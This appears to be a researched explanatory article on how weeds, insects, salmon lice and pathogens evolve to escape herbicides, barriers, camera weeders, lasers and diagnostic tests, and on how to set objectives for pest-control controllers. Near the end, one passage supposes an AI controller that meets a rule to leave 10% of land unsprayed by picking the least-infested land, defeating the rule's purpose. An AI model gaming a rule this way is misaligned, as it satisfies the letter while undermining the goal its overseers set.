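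Failures can also go unrecorded. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* reports that long-term monitoring of Bt maize in the European Union has found no sign of field resistance in a stem-boring moth. *25 years later insecticidal GMOs face insect resistance*, published by Inf'OGM, an outlet that campaigns on genetically modified crops, cites a 2021 report that the same moth had damaged Bt maize. No scientific article seems to have covered the incident, so a literature review would miss it.

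Resistance may also appear in the records long before farmers notice it. *Magnitude and Extent of Helicoverpa zea Resistance Levels to Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab2* notes that scientists had demonstrated practical resistance to one Bt toxin in American cotton by 2005, yet yields of cotton with that toxin peaked between 2010 and 2012. Better varieties, weather or other insecticides could have hidden the toxin's loss of effectiveness. A controller that judged the toxin by yield would have concluded it was still working well.

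### Crop rotation and depth barriers

Farmers often turn to non-chemical methods when chemicals fail. Hicks and colleagues point out that such methods kill herbicide-resistant weeds as readily as susceptible ones, so they should not select for more herbicide resistance. But they can select for other traits.

The corn rootworm is the best-known example. It lays its eggs in the soil in late summer, usually in cornfields, and its larvae hatch the next spring and feed on corn roots. If the farmer has planted soybeans there instead, the larvae starve. Alternating the two crops requires no insecticide and, as *Western corn rootworm adult activity and immigrant resistance to Bt traits* explains, can reduce rootworms in the following corn to almost none.

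Where most farmers alternated corn and soybeans every year, the rotation favored two kinds of insect. By the mid-1990s, many western corn rootworms in parts of Illinois and Indiana were laying eggs in soybean fields, which would be cornfields by the time the larvae hatched. In the northern corn rootworm, a related species, some eggs stay dormant for two winters instead of one. An egg laid in corn then hatches after the soybean year, when corn has returned. In a field that grows corn every year, the extra winter would delay hatching without benefiting the insect.

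Both changes depend on a predictable schedule. A female that lays her eggs in soybeans gains nothing if the next crop is wheat, and a two-year delay in hatching fails if corn returns after three years. Longer or less regular rotations would weaken this selection, but farmers would also grow less of their most profitable crops. Simple rotation still works against rootworms in much of the Corn Belt.

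Salmon farmers have also moved away from chemicals because lice became resistant to most of the main types. Wild fish can serve as a refuge for susceptible lice, but in Norway and other regions where farmed salmon greatly outnumber wild ones, few such lice reach the farms. The infective larvae tend to gather near the surface, so one alternative to chemicals is to put a barrier around the upper part of the cage or keep the salmon in deeper water.

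Larvae that swim deep are more likely to find a host despite the barriers. If swimming depth is heritable, each generation should swim slightly deeper than the last, and farmers would have to extend the barriers further down. Any method that removes some lice and spares others could have a similar effect. Lasers and cleaner fish, for example, favour lice that are hard to see, just as hand weeding has favoured weeds that resemble the crop.

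Laboratory comparisons suggest that larvae from different families differ in how they swim under pressure, so selection probably has some variation to act on. Recent research is testing whether lice are adapting to the barriers. To find out, researchers would need to breed lice from farms with and without barriers and compare how deep the offspring swim, much as Govella's team did with the biting times of mosquitoes. Finding deep-swimming lice on salmon behind a barrier would not be enough to show adaptation, because shallow swimmers cannot reach those fish.

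## Pests and pathogens that evolve to escape detection

A depth barrier keeps out shallow-swimming lice whatever they look like, but weeding robots, delousing lasers and medical tests have to recognize their target before anyone can act on it. An organism can survive these methods by going unrecognized, which requires no intention to deceive. Selection therefore acts on whatever the sensor measures, such as the shape of a leaf, the colour of a louse or a protein in the blood.

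### Weeds that came to look like rice

Barnyard grass usually sprawls along the ground and has red or purple stem bases. In Chinese rice paddies, a second form grows upright, with green stem bases and compact leaves. As seedlings, these plants look so much like rice that farmers struggle to tell them apart. Asian farmers traditionally weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stood out, so the plants that looked most like rice left the most seed. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed the idea in the 1930s.

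The idea remained in dispute until a team led by Longjiang Fan looked for traces of selection in the weed's genes. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes how the team first grew more than 800 samples of barnyard grass from across China in one experimental paddy, with three replicates of each. The next year they repeated the work with about 250 of the samples. Because the plants grew in the same field, differences that persisted among them were unlikely to be plastic responses to different surroundings.

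The team then sequenced the genomes of 328 samples from the Yangtze River basin, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). The rice mimics had less genetic diversity than the ordinary form and showed signs of a bottleneck, a period when few plants left descendants. A bottleneck could have occurred just because a few plants happened to colonize the paddies, so stronger evidence comes from stretches of the genome where the two forms differ sharply and the mimics show signs of selection.

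Fan's team estimated that the mimics split from the ordinary form about 1,000 years ago, during the Song Dynasty, when China's economic centre moved to the Yangtze basin and demand for rice grew quickly. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that farmers may also have weeded more intensively then, because a fast-maturing rice variety allowed two harvests a year. The timing is consistent with weeding having caused the split, but does not prove it.

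A comparison with the United States gives some further support. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there, but the mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. Resembling rice doesn't protect a weed if nobody looks at it before killing it. Nobody yet knows whether the Asian mimics are losing their resemblance now that farmers there use herbicides, or whether the resemblance reduces the plants' survival or reproduction in other ways.

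The "sensor" that a weed escapes can be a method of sorting seeds as well as an eye. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes false flax, a weed that resembles flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size. Weed seeds the same size as flax seeds are hard to separate from the harvest, so farmers may sow them again with the crop.

Some Australian grain farmers collect weed seeds during harvest, but the harvester misses seeds below its cutting height of about 10 centimetres. GRDC's *‘Intelligent’ weeds evolve to evade controls* reports that wild radish growing in crops carried its lowest pods at 8.3 centimetres on average, compared with 20.3 centimetres in control populations, and flowered 11.5 days earlier. Harvesters would still collect enough seed to make the method worthwhile.

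Mimicry usually requires more genetic change than resistance to a herbicide. A single mutation can defeat a herbicide, as the science writer Carl Zimmer notes, whereas barnyard grass changed its leaf width and leaf-base colour and also had to adapt to flooded soil. This is a reason to expect cameras to lose effectiveness more slowly than herbicides do, unless weeds already carry much of the variation that mimicry requires.

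### Camera weeders and ryegrass

Image-based weeders bring visual selection back to mechanized fields. A camera on a sprayer or drone photographs the plants, an algorithm separates crop from weed, and the machine sprays or removes only the weeds. In 2023, Guy Coleman and colleagues argued that this could select for crop mimicry in the same way hand weeding does. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* explains that mimicry requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and a "dupe" that confuses the two, which can be a machine. Coleman considers this more worrying than hand weeding because farmers will use the machines more often and over much larger areas.

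Coleman's thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), describes a greenhouse test of part of this argument with wheat and annual ryegrass. The team trained an algorithm to tell the two species apart, used images to select ryegrass plants that resembled wheat, and crossed them. Coleman reports that two generations of this selection produced heritable changes in the plants' form, with an estimated heritability of 0.43. According to the thesis, this was the first experimental demonstration of its kind.

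A heritability of 0.43 is about four times the estimate for mosquito biting times, so selection by a camera could work quickly. In a hypothetical field, resemblance to wheat follows a bell curve among the ryegrass plants. The camera mistakes for wheat any plant at least two standard deviations more wheat-like than the original average. The machine kills 95% of the plants it recognizes as weeds and misses the rest because of, say, an overhanging leaf.

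| Generation | Average resemblance to wheat (standard deviations above the start) | Ryegrass that the camera takes for wheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 38% |
| 5 | 2.07 | 53% |

The example assumes that variation and heritability stay constant, although selection often reduces variation. It also ignores old seed in the soil and pollen from untreated fields, both of which would slow the change.

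Coleman's experiment therefore shows that ryegrass has heritable variation in how much it resembles wheat, but not how fast mimicry would evolve on a farm. In the greenhouse, the experimenter chose which plants bred, whereas a wheat-like plant in a field would also have to compete with the crop and survive other weed control. If a wheat-like shape reduced seed production, the advantage of escaping the camera would have to outweigh that loss. Two generations of change also don't show that ryegrass could come to resemble wheat closely enough to escape detection by a commercial machine.

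Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, told GROW that computers may cope better with mimicry than people do because they don't get tired or bored, and so make fewer errors in repetitive work. Fewer errors leave fewer weeds alive, but they can also strengthen selection for mimicry. A tired worker misses weeds of every kind, and the ordinary ones that survive dilute the mimics. If the machine in the example missed only 1% of recognizable weeds instead of 5%, average resemblance would rise by 0.71 standard deviations in the first generation instead of 0.31.

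Current machines still miss many weeds. *DINOv3 Meets YOLO26 for Weed Detection in Vegetable Crops* (2026) cites a lettuce sprayer that hit 84.5% of weeds in the field. If the misses are unrelated to the weeds' inherited appearance, they slow the evolution of mimicry but leave more weeds alive.

Weeds might also escape detection by growing at a different time. Coleman's thesis found that detection models confused similar-looking classes and were only moderately good at recognizing growth stages they had not been trained on. A weed at an unfamiliar stage when the machine passed could survive even if it didn't look like wheat.

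### Salmon lice, lasers and cleaner fish

Since 2014 the Norwegian company Stingray has sold salmon farmers underwater units that photograph passing fish, use machine vision to identify lice on them and fire a laser pulse at each suspected louse. If the software is worse at recognizing pale or small lice, those lice should survive more often.

Selection also requires the lasers to kill lice. In *Salmon lice survive the straight shooter* (2020), Bui, Geitung and colleagues compared three cages on a commercial farm that had two laser nodes each with three that had none. Each cage held about 160,000 salmon. After 54 days, the fish carried an average of 1.26 mobile lice in the laser cages and 1.25 in the others.

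The nodes fired between 0.04 and 0.38 pulses per louse per day. If every pulse had killed a louse, the lasers would have removed 4% to 38% of the mobile lice daily. At 10% a day, a louse present throughout the trial would have had about a 0.3% chance of surviving. Bui and colleagues therefore think that most pulses either hit something other than a louse or failed to remove the louse they hit. The node in one cage was not working for the last 20 days, but the other two laser cages had no fewer lice than the control cages.

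A laser that rarely kills lice exerts little selection on them. Few lice had been exposed to one in 2021, when Coates and colleagues estimated that about 200 of Norway's roughly 4,000 cages (5%) had the system.

More recent figures suggest wider use and better results. In *Control of Parasitic Salmon Lice Lepeophtheirus salmonis Through Optical Laser-Delousing* (2025), Worm, Bulla and colleagues analysed public records from all reporting Norwegian sites in 2023. Sites with lasers accounted for 10.9% of production weeks but only 5.9% of the weeks in which farmers used another lice treatment. At a sea temperature of 10°C, the chance of needing such a treatment in a given week was 5.1% with lasers and 10.1% without. The laser sites did not have more lice, so the farmers there do not seem to have simply tolerated more of them.

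Three of the four researchers work for Stingray, and farms were not randomly assigned to use lasers. The analysis adjusted for temperature, but farms that buy an expensive new system may also differ in location, management or money for other precautions. The 2020 trial had a proper control group but covered one farm, one winter and an older version of the system. The size of the lasers' effect therefore remains uncertain. If the newer estimate is about right, the lasers are now killing enough lice to exert some selection where farmers use them.

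The many sites without lasers probably slow any adaptation. Lice larvae can drift for weeks and travel tens of kilometres, so most lice in a cage with a laser may descend from lice that were never exposed to one. This effect would weaken as more farms installed lasers, and drifting larvae would then spread any successful variant along the coast.

Cleaner fish, small species such as wrasse and lumpfish that eat lice off salmon, offer a longer-running test of visual selection. Farmers began using them around 1990. Salmon farms stocked more than 60 million in 2019, according to Mattilsynet's *Is widespread cleanerfish use driving the evolution of transparent lice?*, an application to the Norwegian food safety authority. Some farms then reported unusually transparent lice. In Fish Farming Expert's *Salmon farmers get the all clear over translucent lice*, one observer describes large numbers that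 the cleaner fish had not eaten. Kristin Ottesen of the fish-health firm HaVet was less concerned, because lice naturally vary in shade with the salmon's colour, their position on it and how recently they have moulted.

In *The potential for cleaner fish‐driven evolution in the salmon louse Lepeophtheirus salmonis*, Hamre, Oldham and colleagues (2021) scored the pigment of lice kept under different conditions and found that the environment strongly influenced it. Lice of the same strain differed in colour between indoor and outdoor tanks, and lice on a salmon's shaded belly were paler than those on its back. Oldham said in Fish Farming Expert's *Study sheds sunlight on mystery of transparent lice* that light had a large effect but that a genetic change remained possible. To detect one, researchers would first have to document what lice look like now under different conditions.

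In a later comparison of sea cages, lice in cages with cleaner fish were no paler on average after a full production cycle than lice in cages without them. Because so many larvae drift in from elsewhere, this comparison mainly tests whether cleaner fish eat dark lice more often than pale ones, not whether the population has evolved over thirty years. It suggests that cleaner fish, at the numbers farms normally use, select only weakly for pale lice. Lumpfish may still select for pale lice to some extent, since *Delousing performance of ballan wrasse (Labrus bergylta) and lumpfish (Cyclopterus lumpus)* (2026) describes hard-to-see lice as a challenge for them.

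Colour could still evolve even if it depends strongly on light, because the response to light can itself evolve. Coates and colleagues give the example of a water flea that normally responds to strong ultraviolet light by producing a dark pigment that blocks it. In lakes where people had introduced fish that hunt by sight, selection favoured fleas that stayed pale in any light. The need for protection from ultraviolet light may limit how pale salmon lice can become. Snorkel cages, a type of depth barrier, could weaken this limit by keeping the salmon and their lice out of strong light. Coates and colleagues therefore expect snorkels and cleaner fish to reinforce each other's selection for pale lice. The farm in the 2020 laser trial also used snorkels.

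### Infections that standard tests missed

An infection that a test misses often goes untreated and continues to spread. In 2006, chlamydia diagnoses in the Swedish county of Halland fell unexpectedly by about 25%. The laboratory there re-examined samples with a different test and found a variant that lacked the stretch of DNA that two manufacturers' tests relied on.

Swedish counties had bought tests from different manufacturers, which allowed a natural comparison. In counties whose tests had missed the variant, it caused between about a fifth and two-thirds of cases once laboratories could detect it. It caused less than a fifth in counties that had always used a test that detected it. Standard antibiotics still worked against the variant, and researchers found no sign that it grew better than other strains, so its main advantage was probably that some tests missed it. Laboratories switched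 tests, manufacturers redesigned theirs to detect more than one target, and the variant's share later declined.

Many rapid malaria tests detect a protein made by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, but some of these parasites have lost the genes for it. Health workers in Eritrea noticed patients who tested negative even though parasites were visible in their blood under a microscope. Eritrea switched to a different type of test in 2016.

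Such variants may also spread for reasons other than testing. They were common in the Peruvian Amazon, where health workers had mainly diagnosed malaria by microscope, so chance or the movement of people may have spread them there. In Ethiopia, however, genetic surveys found signs of recent selection for parasites that the tests miss.

The World Health Organization advises countries to survey for these parasites by comparing tests that rely on different signals, and to change tests when the missing genes cause the standard one to miss more than 5% of *falciparum* cases among patients with symptoms. It sets this threshold because the alternatives have tended to be less sensitive, so switching below roughly 5% could cause health workers to miss more infections than it would reveal.

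In both diseases, people noticed the gap because they had information that did not come from the failing test. In Halland, the number of positive results fell as the test became worse. A controller rewarded for reducing confirmed cases would have recorded the drop as a success.

### Why retraining can miss the escapees

A company can respond to a changing pest by retraining the detector on new images, and it could update a camera's software faster than weeds or lice produce a new generation. This gives machines an advantage over cleaner fish. Coates and colleagues point out that a predator used against a pest can evolve in response to it, but salmon farms do not breed from the cleaner fish that ate the most lice.

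The benefit of continued training depends on which images go into the training set. Bui and colleagues report that Stingray's nodes send pictures of lice to a database, which the company uses to keep training its system. If such a database contained only pictures of lice the system had already detected, it would show mostly the kinds of lice that were easy to find.

Suppose a field contains 1,000 ryegrass plants, of which 100 resemble wheat. The camera detects 95% of the ordinary plants and 10% of the mimics.

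| | Ordinary | Mimics | Mimics as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Detected and confirmed | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Missed | 45 | 90 | 67% |

An engineer who checked every detection would find all 865 correct. Retraining on them would make the detector better at recognizing ordinary ryegrass, although two-thirds of the surviving ryegrass would be mimics. If the engineer also labelled every unflagged plant as wheat, the training set would include 90 mimics labelled as wheat, and the detector would learn to spare them.

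The remedy is to check some of the plants the camera did not flag, but most of these are crop. If the same field held 100,000 wheat plants, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged plants would contain about one missed weed on average. An inspector could search more efficiently by waiting until the plants flower, when wheat and ryegrass are easier to tell apart, or by looking between the crop rows.

People can also label whole images instead of checking the machine's detections. Rothamsted Research's *Artificial intelligence trained spot black grass growing amongst crops* describes how staff marked more than 12,000 black-grass plants and 10,000 other weeds in almost 5,000 field images. They then mapped black-grass across the farm to validate the detector. These methods find weeds that a camera misses but a person can recognize. They would be less useful against a mimic as good as the barnyard grass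 that deceived rice farmers. Detecting such a mimic might require a genetic test or a later inspection.

A drop in a detector's accuracy also does not by itself show that weeds have evolved. *DINOv3 Meets YOLO26* cites detectors that scored between 95.7% and 98.7% on a standard measure when tested in the season they were trained on. One scored 81.5% in another season. Differences in light, weather and growth stage could cause such a drop without any genetic change. To separate the two causes, researchers could store seed each year, grow old and new samples side by side, and run the original detector on both. Without stored seed, an evolved change could go unnoticed for years among ordinary differences between seasons.

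### Second sensors, random treatment and marked crops

Law suggests adding sensors for infrared or other wavelengths, which a weed may reflect differently from the crop even if the two look the same to an ordinary camera. Suppose that in the hypothetical ryegrass field, a second sensor also misclassifies 2% of the weeds as wheat, and the machine acts if either sensor flags a plant. If the two sensors respond to unrelated traits, only about 1 plant in 1,900 initially escapes both, so resembling wheat to one sensor gives a plant almost no protection.

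The next table compares this with killing some of the unflagged plants at random, using the same assumptions as before.

| Method | Generations until half the ryegrass goes unrecognized |
|---|---|
| One camera | 5 |
| One camera, with 50% of unflagged plants also treated at random | 7 |
| One camera, with 90% of unflagged plants also treated at random | about 32 |
| Two sensors that respond to unrelated traits | about 33 |
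| Two sensors that respond to the same trait | 5 |

The second sensor helps for the same reason as a second herbicide in a mixture, and it fails in the same way, when a single change in the plant defeats both. A change in leaf structure, for example, could alter both a plant's shape and how it reflects infrared light. The tests that exposed the Swedish chlamydia variant were useful because they had a different target from the tests that missed it.

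A machine that treats a plant when either sensor flags it will also treat more of the crop by mistake. If each sensor wrongly flags 1% of wheat plants, and their errors are independent, the machine will treat almost 2% of the wheat. Requiring both sensors to agree would protect the crop but make escape easier, because a weed would have to evade only one of them. According to Law, programmers and farmers will have to decide which kind of error they prefer.

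Spraying unflagged plants at random reduces the advantage a weed gains from going unrecognized, but it has to cover most of those plants to delay mimicry for long. Unflagged plants include the crop, so the method works only with a herbicide that the crop tolerates. At 90% coverage, the farmer would also lose most of the savings that justified buying the machine.

Spraying whole patches is a more practical approach. Seed World's *AI Cameras Take on One of UK Farming's Toughest Weeds* (2025) describes the black-grass system that Rothamsted helped to train. Its 28 cameras map infested zones, and the sprayer treats each zone instead of individual plants. A mimic that grows among recognizable black-grass is therefore sprayed along with its neighbours, and it benefits from its appearance only once mimics fill most of a patch. Gao, Ding and colleagues note in *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities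 for Site-Specific Weed Management* (2026) that patch spraying wastes herbicide because it is less precise than treating single plants. This imprecision may keep the method effective against mimicry for longer, but spraying still selects for herbicide resistance.

Another approach is to locate the crop seedlings and weed all the remaining ground. *Crop detection technologies, mechanical weeding executive parts and working performance*, a review of mechanical weeders, recommends this because machines sow crops at regular distances, which makes crop plants easier to locate than weeds. A mimic between the rows would then die however closely it resembled the crop. One close to a crop plant might still survive, so selection could favour weeds that emerge there.

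If crop plants are marked, a weeding robot does not have to identify them by appearance. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, make crop plants "machine readable" with markers that a robot can detect. The Weed Science Society of America's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Growers Win the Weed Wars?* (2021) reports that their robots recognized 99.7% of crop plants, even among dense weeds. A robot that removed everything else would destroy about 3 crop plants in 1,000. Weeds cannot inherit a mark that people apply to the crop, so selection for looking like the crop should largely disappear. The society describes the method for vegetables and other specialty crops. It would be much harder to use on wheat, which has more than a million plants per hectare.

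Coleman recommends combining cameras with other kinds of weed control, but this helps only if the methods do not share a detector. If one algorithm guides both a hoe and a herbicide sprayer, a weed that it mistakes for wheat escapes both because, as Coleman says, "the algorithm is making the selection in both instances". On salmon farms, lice that are hard to see could escape both lasers and cleaner fish, since both find lice by sight.

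## Choosing the objective and its time horizon

Better sensors and drug sequences help a controller pursue its objective, but someone still has to choose the objective. The choice is hard because harsh control can look best for years before it fails. Suppose harsh spraying earns a farm 10 units of profit a season for five seasons, then 2 a season once resistance spreads, while restrained spraying earns 8 every season.

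| Seasons counted | Harsh total | Restrained total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 52 | 48 |
| 7 | 54 | 56 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 |

If every season counts equally, harsh control wins over horizons of up to six seasons and restrained control wins from seven on.

A discount factor γ makes restraint harder to justify, because its benefits come late. With an endless horizon, the totals are

harsh = (10 − 8γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

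restrained = 8 / (1 − γ)

The term 8γ⁵ represents the drop from 10 to 2 that begins after five seasons. Restraint wins when γ⁵ is more than 1/4, or γ is more than about 0.76. Restraint takes eight seasons to overtake harsh control with γ = 0.9 and eleven with γ = 0.8, but it never does with γ = 0.75. A designer who picks γ to make training easier may therefore unknowingly decide whether the farm will still have a working herbicide in ten years.

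### A longer horizon

Livingston, Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues (2015) compared short and long horizons for glyphosate use in *The Economics of Glyphosate Resistance Management in Corn and Soybean Production*, published by the US Department of Agriculture. They simulated 20 years of horseweed, a common weed that has evolved resistance. Each year a simulated grower sees how many weed seeds are in the field and how resistant they are, then picks one of six combinations of glyphosate and two other herbicides. One grower ignores resistance and maximizes the current year's return, while the other manages resistance by maximizing the return over all 20 years, with a discount factor of 0.95 a year.

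| Crop | Years with glyphosate: ignoring | Years with glyphosate: managing | Yearly return per acre: ignoring | Yearly return per acre: managing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn and soybeans in rotation | 12 | 9 | $323 | $379 |
| Corn every year | 7 | 6 | $367 | $431 |
| Soybeans every year | 20 | 9 | $161 | $183 |

The grower who managed resistance usually avoided using glyphosate two years in a row, and mostly combined it with the other two herbicides. This added $2 to $7 per acre to herbicide costs and reduced the first-year return, but the grower was ahead overall after about two years. If the model is right, managing glyphosate resistance pays off soon enough to benefit even a tenant with a three-year lease.

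Evidence from real farms is less clear. Livingston and colleagues used survey data to compare growers matched on characteristics such as farm size. In 2012, soybean growers who used glyphosate alone earned about $49 less per acre than those who added another herbicide. For corn in 2010, the difference was small enough to be chance. However, growers who combine herbicides may also be better managers in ways the survey did not record. In a field study of 156 growers in six states, described in the economics magazine Choices, managing resistance cost slightly more and made no significant difference to net returns. Managing resistance therefore seems cheap in the short run, though not always profitable.

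Growers also have reason to discount a herbicide's future value if a new product may soon replace it. If glyphosate has a 10% chance each year of becoming obsolete, it makes sense to multiply its future value by 0.9 for each year ahead. Many growers reportedly expect new herbicides to arrive in time, but Livingston and colleagues point out that no major new active ingredient had reached the market in the previous 20 years.

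A second model, in Yu, Khanna and colleagues' *Herbicide-resistant weed management with robots* (2024), simulates corn farmers who can fight waterhemp with herbicides, with robots that hoe between the rows, or with both. University of Illinois College of ACES's *New Illinois study explores adoption of robotic weeding to fight superweeds* gives the main figures for a robot that costs $20,000. A short-sighted farmer, who plans one year at a time, buys no robots until more than 5% of weed seeds are resistant. This farmer sprays for six years and switches entirely to robots in the seventh, when the herbicides have failed. A far-sighted farmer starts using robots when 0.0001% of the seeds are resistant, and in year seven uses them on 75% of the land and herbicides on the rest. The far-sighted farmer earns less at first but more after year six.

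Yet the short-sighted farmer ends up with less resistance, because he gives up herbicides entirely, which removes the selection for resistance. The far-sighted farmer keeps spraying a little because it is profitable. Atallah, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Economics of Adopting Weeding Robots*, find that the far-sighted farmer has lower resistance in most years and may have higher resistance only in the long run. Maximizing long-run profit is therefore different from preserving susceptibility. A government that wants low resistance for its own sake would have to include it in the objective.

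The model also assumes that resistant waterhemp produces fewer seeds, so that susceptibility recovers when farmers spray less. This is doubtful, because resistance declined little when Tranel's group kept waterhemp without herbicide. The case for buying robots early may still hold, since Yu (2023), in the dissertation *Economic, biophysical, and behavioral drivers for robotic weed control*, found that farmers have more reason to adopt them if resistance reduces the weed's seed production less. Yu also found that the discount rate had no consistent effect on adoption, so greater patience would not reliably lead farmers to buy robots.

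Planning further ahead also relies more on forecasts of how the population will evolve, and these are often poor. The person who holds back now may not be there to benefit later. Atallah gives the example of farmers who have to renew their lease every year. Such a farmer may do best by spraying heavily, even if they understand resistance well.

### A value for remaining susceptibility

A controller with a fixed horizon gains nothing by leaving anything useful behind at the end. In the example of harsh and restrained control, suppose the controller can switch plans and restrained seasons leave the weeds as susceptible as before. Over 20 seasons, 15 restrained seasons followed by five harsh ones earn 170, compared with 160 for restraint throughout, so the longer horizon only delays the loss of the herbicide.

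Designers can correct this by adding a final reward V for a population that is still susceptible:

total = sum of the seasons' profits + V × (susceptible share at the end)

The five harsh seasons yield 10 extra units but lose V, so without discounting, restraint is better whenever V is more than 10. Including V lets a controller with a short horizon act as though it had a long one. A landowner could do the same with a one-year lease by testing seed from the field when the lease ends and paying the tenant if the herbicide still works. A conservation manager could place a final value on the variety of types in a population as well as on its size.

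Setting V is difficult because it depends on how long the treatment would have remained useful. In the example, keeping the weeds susceptible is worth 6 units in each later season, so it is worth 12 units to a farmer who takes over the field for two seasons and 120 to one who takes it over for 20.

The susceptible share is also a poor measure of how many effective treatments are left. In the worked example of resistance at the start of this article, more than 99% of the population was still susceptible after three treatments, so the controller would have lost less than 1% of V even though it had used up three of the five treatments that worked well. It would be better to base the reward on an estimate of the number of effective treatments left, but this would require tests sensitive enough to detect rare resistant organisms.

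### Weights in the cost function

Most objectives combine several goals, and the designer has to decide how much each one counts. Calà Campana, Incremona and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Drug Therapies for Antimicrobial Resistance with Horizontal Transfer*, show how much can depend on these weights. They simulated an infection over 72 hours, with bacteria that can resist one drug, several or none. Bacteria can gain resistance by mutation or from one another, and the immune system kills resistant and susceptible ones equally well. In their main simulations, the controller minimizes

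cost = sum over time of (bacteria + λ × drug concentration) + bacteria at the end

where λ (lambda) is the weight on drug use. In one scenario with two drugs and about 8 million bacteria, they tried three values of λ with a controller that could change the treatment every eight hours.

| Weight on drug use (λ) | Length of treatment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 hours |
| 0.001 | 24 hours |
| 0 | until the 72 hours end |

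The infection cleared within about 20 hours each time, so the weight on drug use mainly determined how long treatment continued once few or no bacteria were left. The weight had little effect before then because, in the units used, the bacteria at the start add about 8 million to the objective being minimized, while the drugs add at most about 0.2 even with the largest weight. The objective's totals for the 16-hour and 24-hour plans differ by less than 0.01%. A weight of 0.1, which may look moderate, therefore puts almost no penalty on drug use until the infection has almost gone.

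The extra hours could matter much more in a real patient, because the model tracks only the infection and not the bacteria elsewhere in the body. Calà Campana and colleagues assume that side effects, including the promotion of resistance, are proportional to drug concentration, so the single weight λ has to account for all of them. The simulation gives no basis for choosing λ, but a designer can at least try several values and compare the resulting treatments, as the team did.

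The last term of the cost function depends on how many bacteria are left but not on their type, so a thousand resistant bacteria add the same penalty as a thousand susceptible ones. This makes sense for the simulated patient, whose immune system can clear any infection of fewer than about 3.7 million bacteria. It makes less sense if the bacteria spread to someone else, because the resistant ones would be harder to treat.

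A short horizon can be good enough when the objective covers nothing after the infection. In the same simulations, the controller looked only one hour ahead each time it chose a treatment, yet its total cost was within 5% of the best plan for the full 72 hours in every scenario.

### Limits on harm

If a harm is only given a weight in the objective, the controller can accept any amount of it in exchange for enough benefit. A limit prevents this by setting, for example, a maximum number of pests, a maximum tumour size or a minimum profit in every season. Limits are easy to state and check, and they exclude plans that achieve a good total but involve a disaster along the way, such as the huge temporary outbreaks that Kratz and colleagues avoided by discounting.

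A limit can also rule out sacrifices that are worth making. Livingston and colleagues' far-sighted grower earned less in the first year, so a rule against any fall in yearly income would have blocked a plan that soon paid off. Similarly, a limit on resistance to the current drug would have forbidden Maltas and Wood's best long-run policy, because it sometimes gave a drug that the bacteria strongly resisted.

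A limit on present harm may not prevent later harm either. If the farm in the first example had to earn at least 5 units every season, harsh control would satisfy the rule for five seasons and break it in the sixth, by which time the herbicide would have failed. The rule would prevent this only if the controller planned at least six seasons ahead.

### A mandatory reserve

A regulator can instead require the controller to leave part of the population untreated, as with the refuges for Bt crops. *The Effects of Age, Exposure History and Malaria Infection on the Susceptibility* applies the same reasoning to insecticides against mosquitoes. In the worked example, treating 80% of the population instead of all of it would increase the time until half the organisms are resistant from about 5 rounds to about 10, but 24% of the susceptible pests would survive each round instead of 5%.

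A reserve needs no discount factor or estimate of what susceptibility will be worth, and inspectors can check whether it exists. This makes it attractive when nobody trusts the forecasts. But its best size still depends on biology, and farmers may not comply, as happened with Bt cotton refuges in India.

An AI controller could also comply with a rule on unsprayed land in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. If it must leave 10% of the land unsprayed and is rewarded for killing pests, it will choose the 10% with the fewest pests, and almost the whole population will still be exposed to the treatment. A rule based on the share of pests left untreated would be better than one based on area, though compliance would be much harder to check.

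### Insecticides that kill only old mosquitoes

A controller can sometimes achieve its real goal without greatly reducing the pest's reproduction. Read, Lynch and Thomas (2009) identified such an opportunity with mosquitoes in *How to Make Evolution-Proof Insecticides for Malaria Control*. A female feeds on blood and lays eggs in a cycle of two to four days, and between 20% and 40% of females die in each cycle even without insecticide. A mosquito that picks up the malaria parasite cannot infect a person until about 10 to 14 days later. Most mosquitoes therefore die before they can transmit malaria, and females too young to transmit it lay most of the eggs.

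An insecticide that killed only older female mosquitoes could stop most malaria transmission while still allowing most reproduction. Read and colleagues compared it with an ordinary fast-acting insecticide in a model based on four places with intense malaria. They assumed that 80% of houses or beds had protection.

| | Kills on first contact | Kills from the fourth cycle on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cut in infectious bites | 99.8% | 94.2% |
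| Loss of a susceptible female's offspring | about 85% | 22% |
| Offspring of a resistant female, relative to a susceptible one | 6.5 | 1.28 |

If resistance started at one in a million and these advantages stayed constant, resistant mosquitoes would become as common as susceptible ones after about 7 generations with the fast insecticide and 56 with the late-acting one. This rough calculation leaves out the effects of mating.

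Resistance may not spread at all if it also reduces the number of offspring a female has. Suppose it reduces them to 78% of the normal number. With the late-acting insecticide, a resistant female's relative success is then 1.28 × 0.78, or almost exactly 1, so resistance gives no advantage. With the fast insecticide, resistant females would still do about five times as well as susceptible ones. Read and colleagues therefore call a late-acting insecticide potentially "evolution-proof". An even smaller reduction in offspring would be enough to stop resistance from spreading if the insecticide mainly killed infected mosquitoes, as some fungi seem to do.

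Read and colleagues knew of only one field estimate of the fitness cost of resistance. It came from a mosquito that does not carry malaria, and it put the fitness of resistant insects at 63% to 72% of normal. A cost that large would be more than enough for a late-acting insecticide to prevent resistance. But they acknowledge that the cost can also be negligible, or can fade as other genes compensate for it, as happens in bacteria. The insecticide would then only delay resistance.

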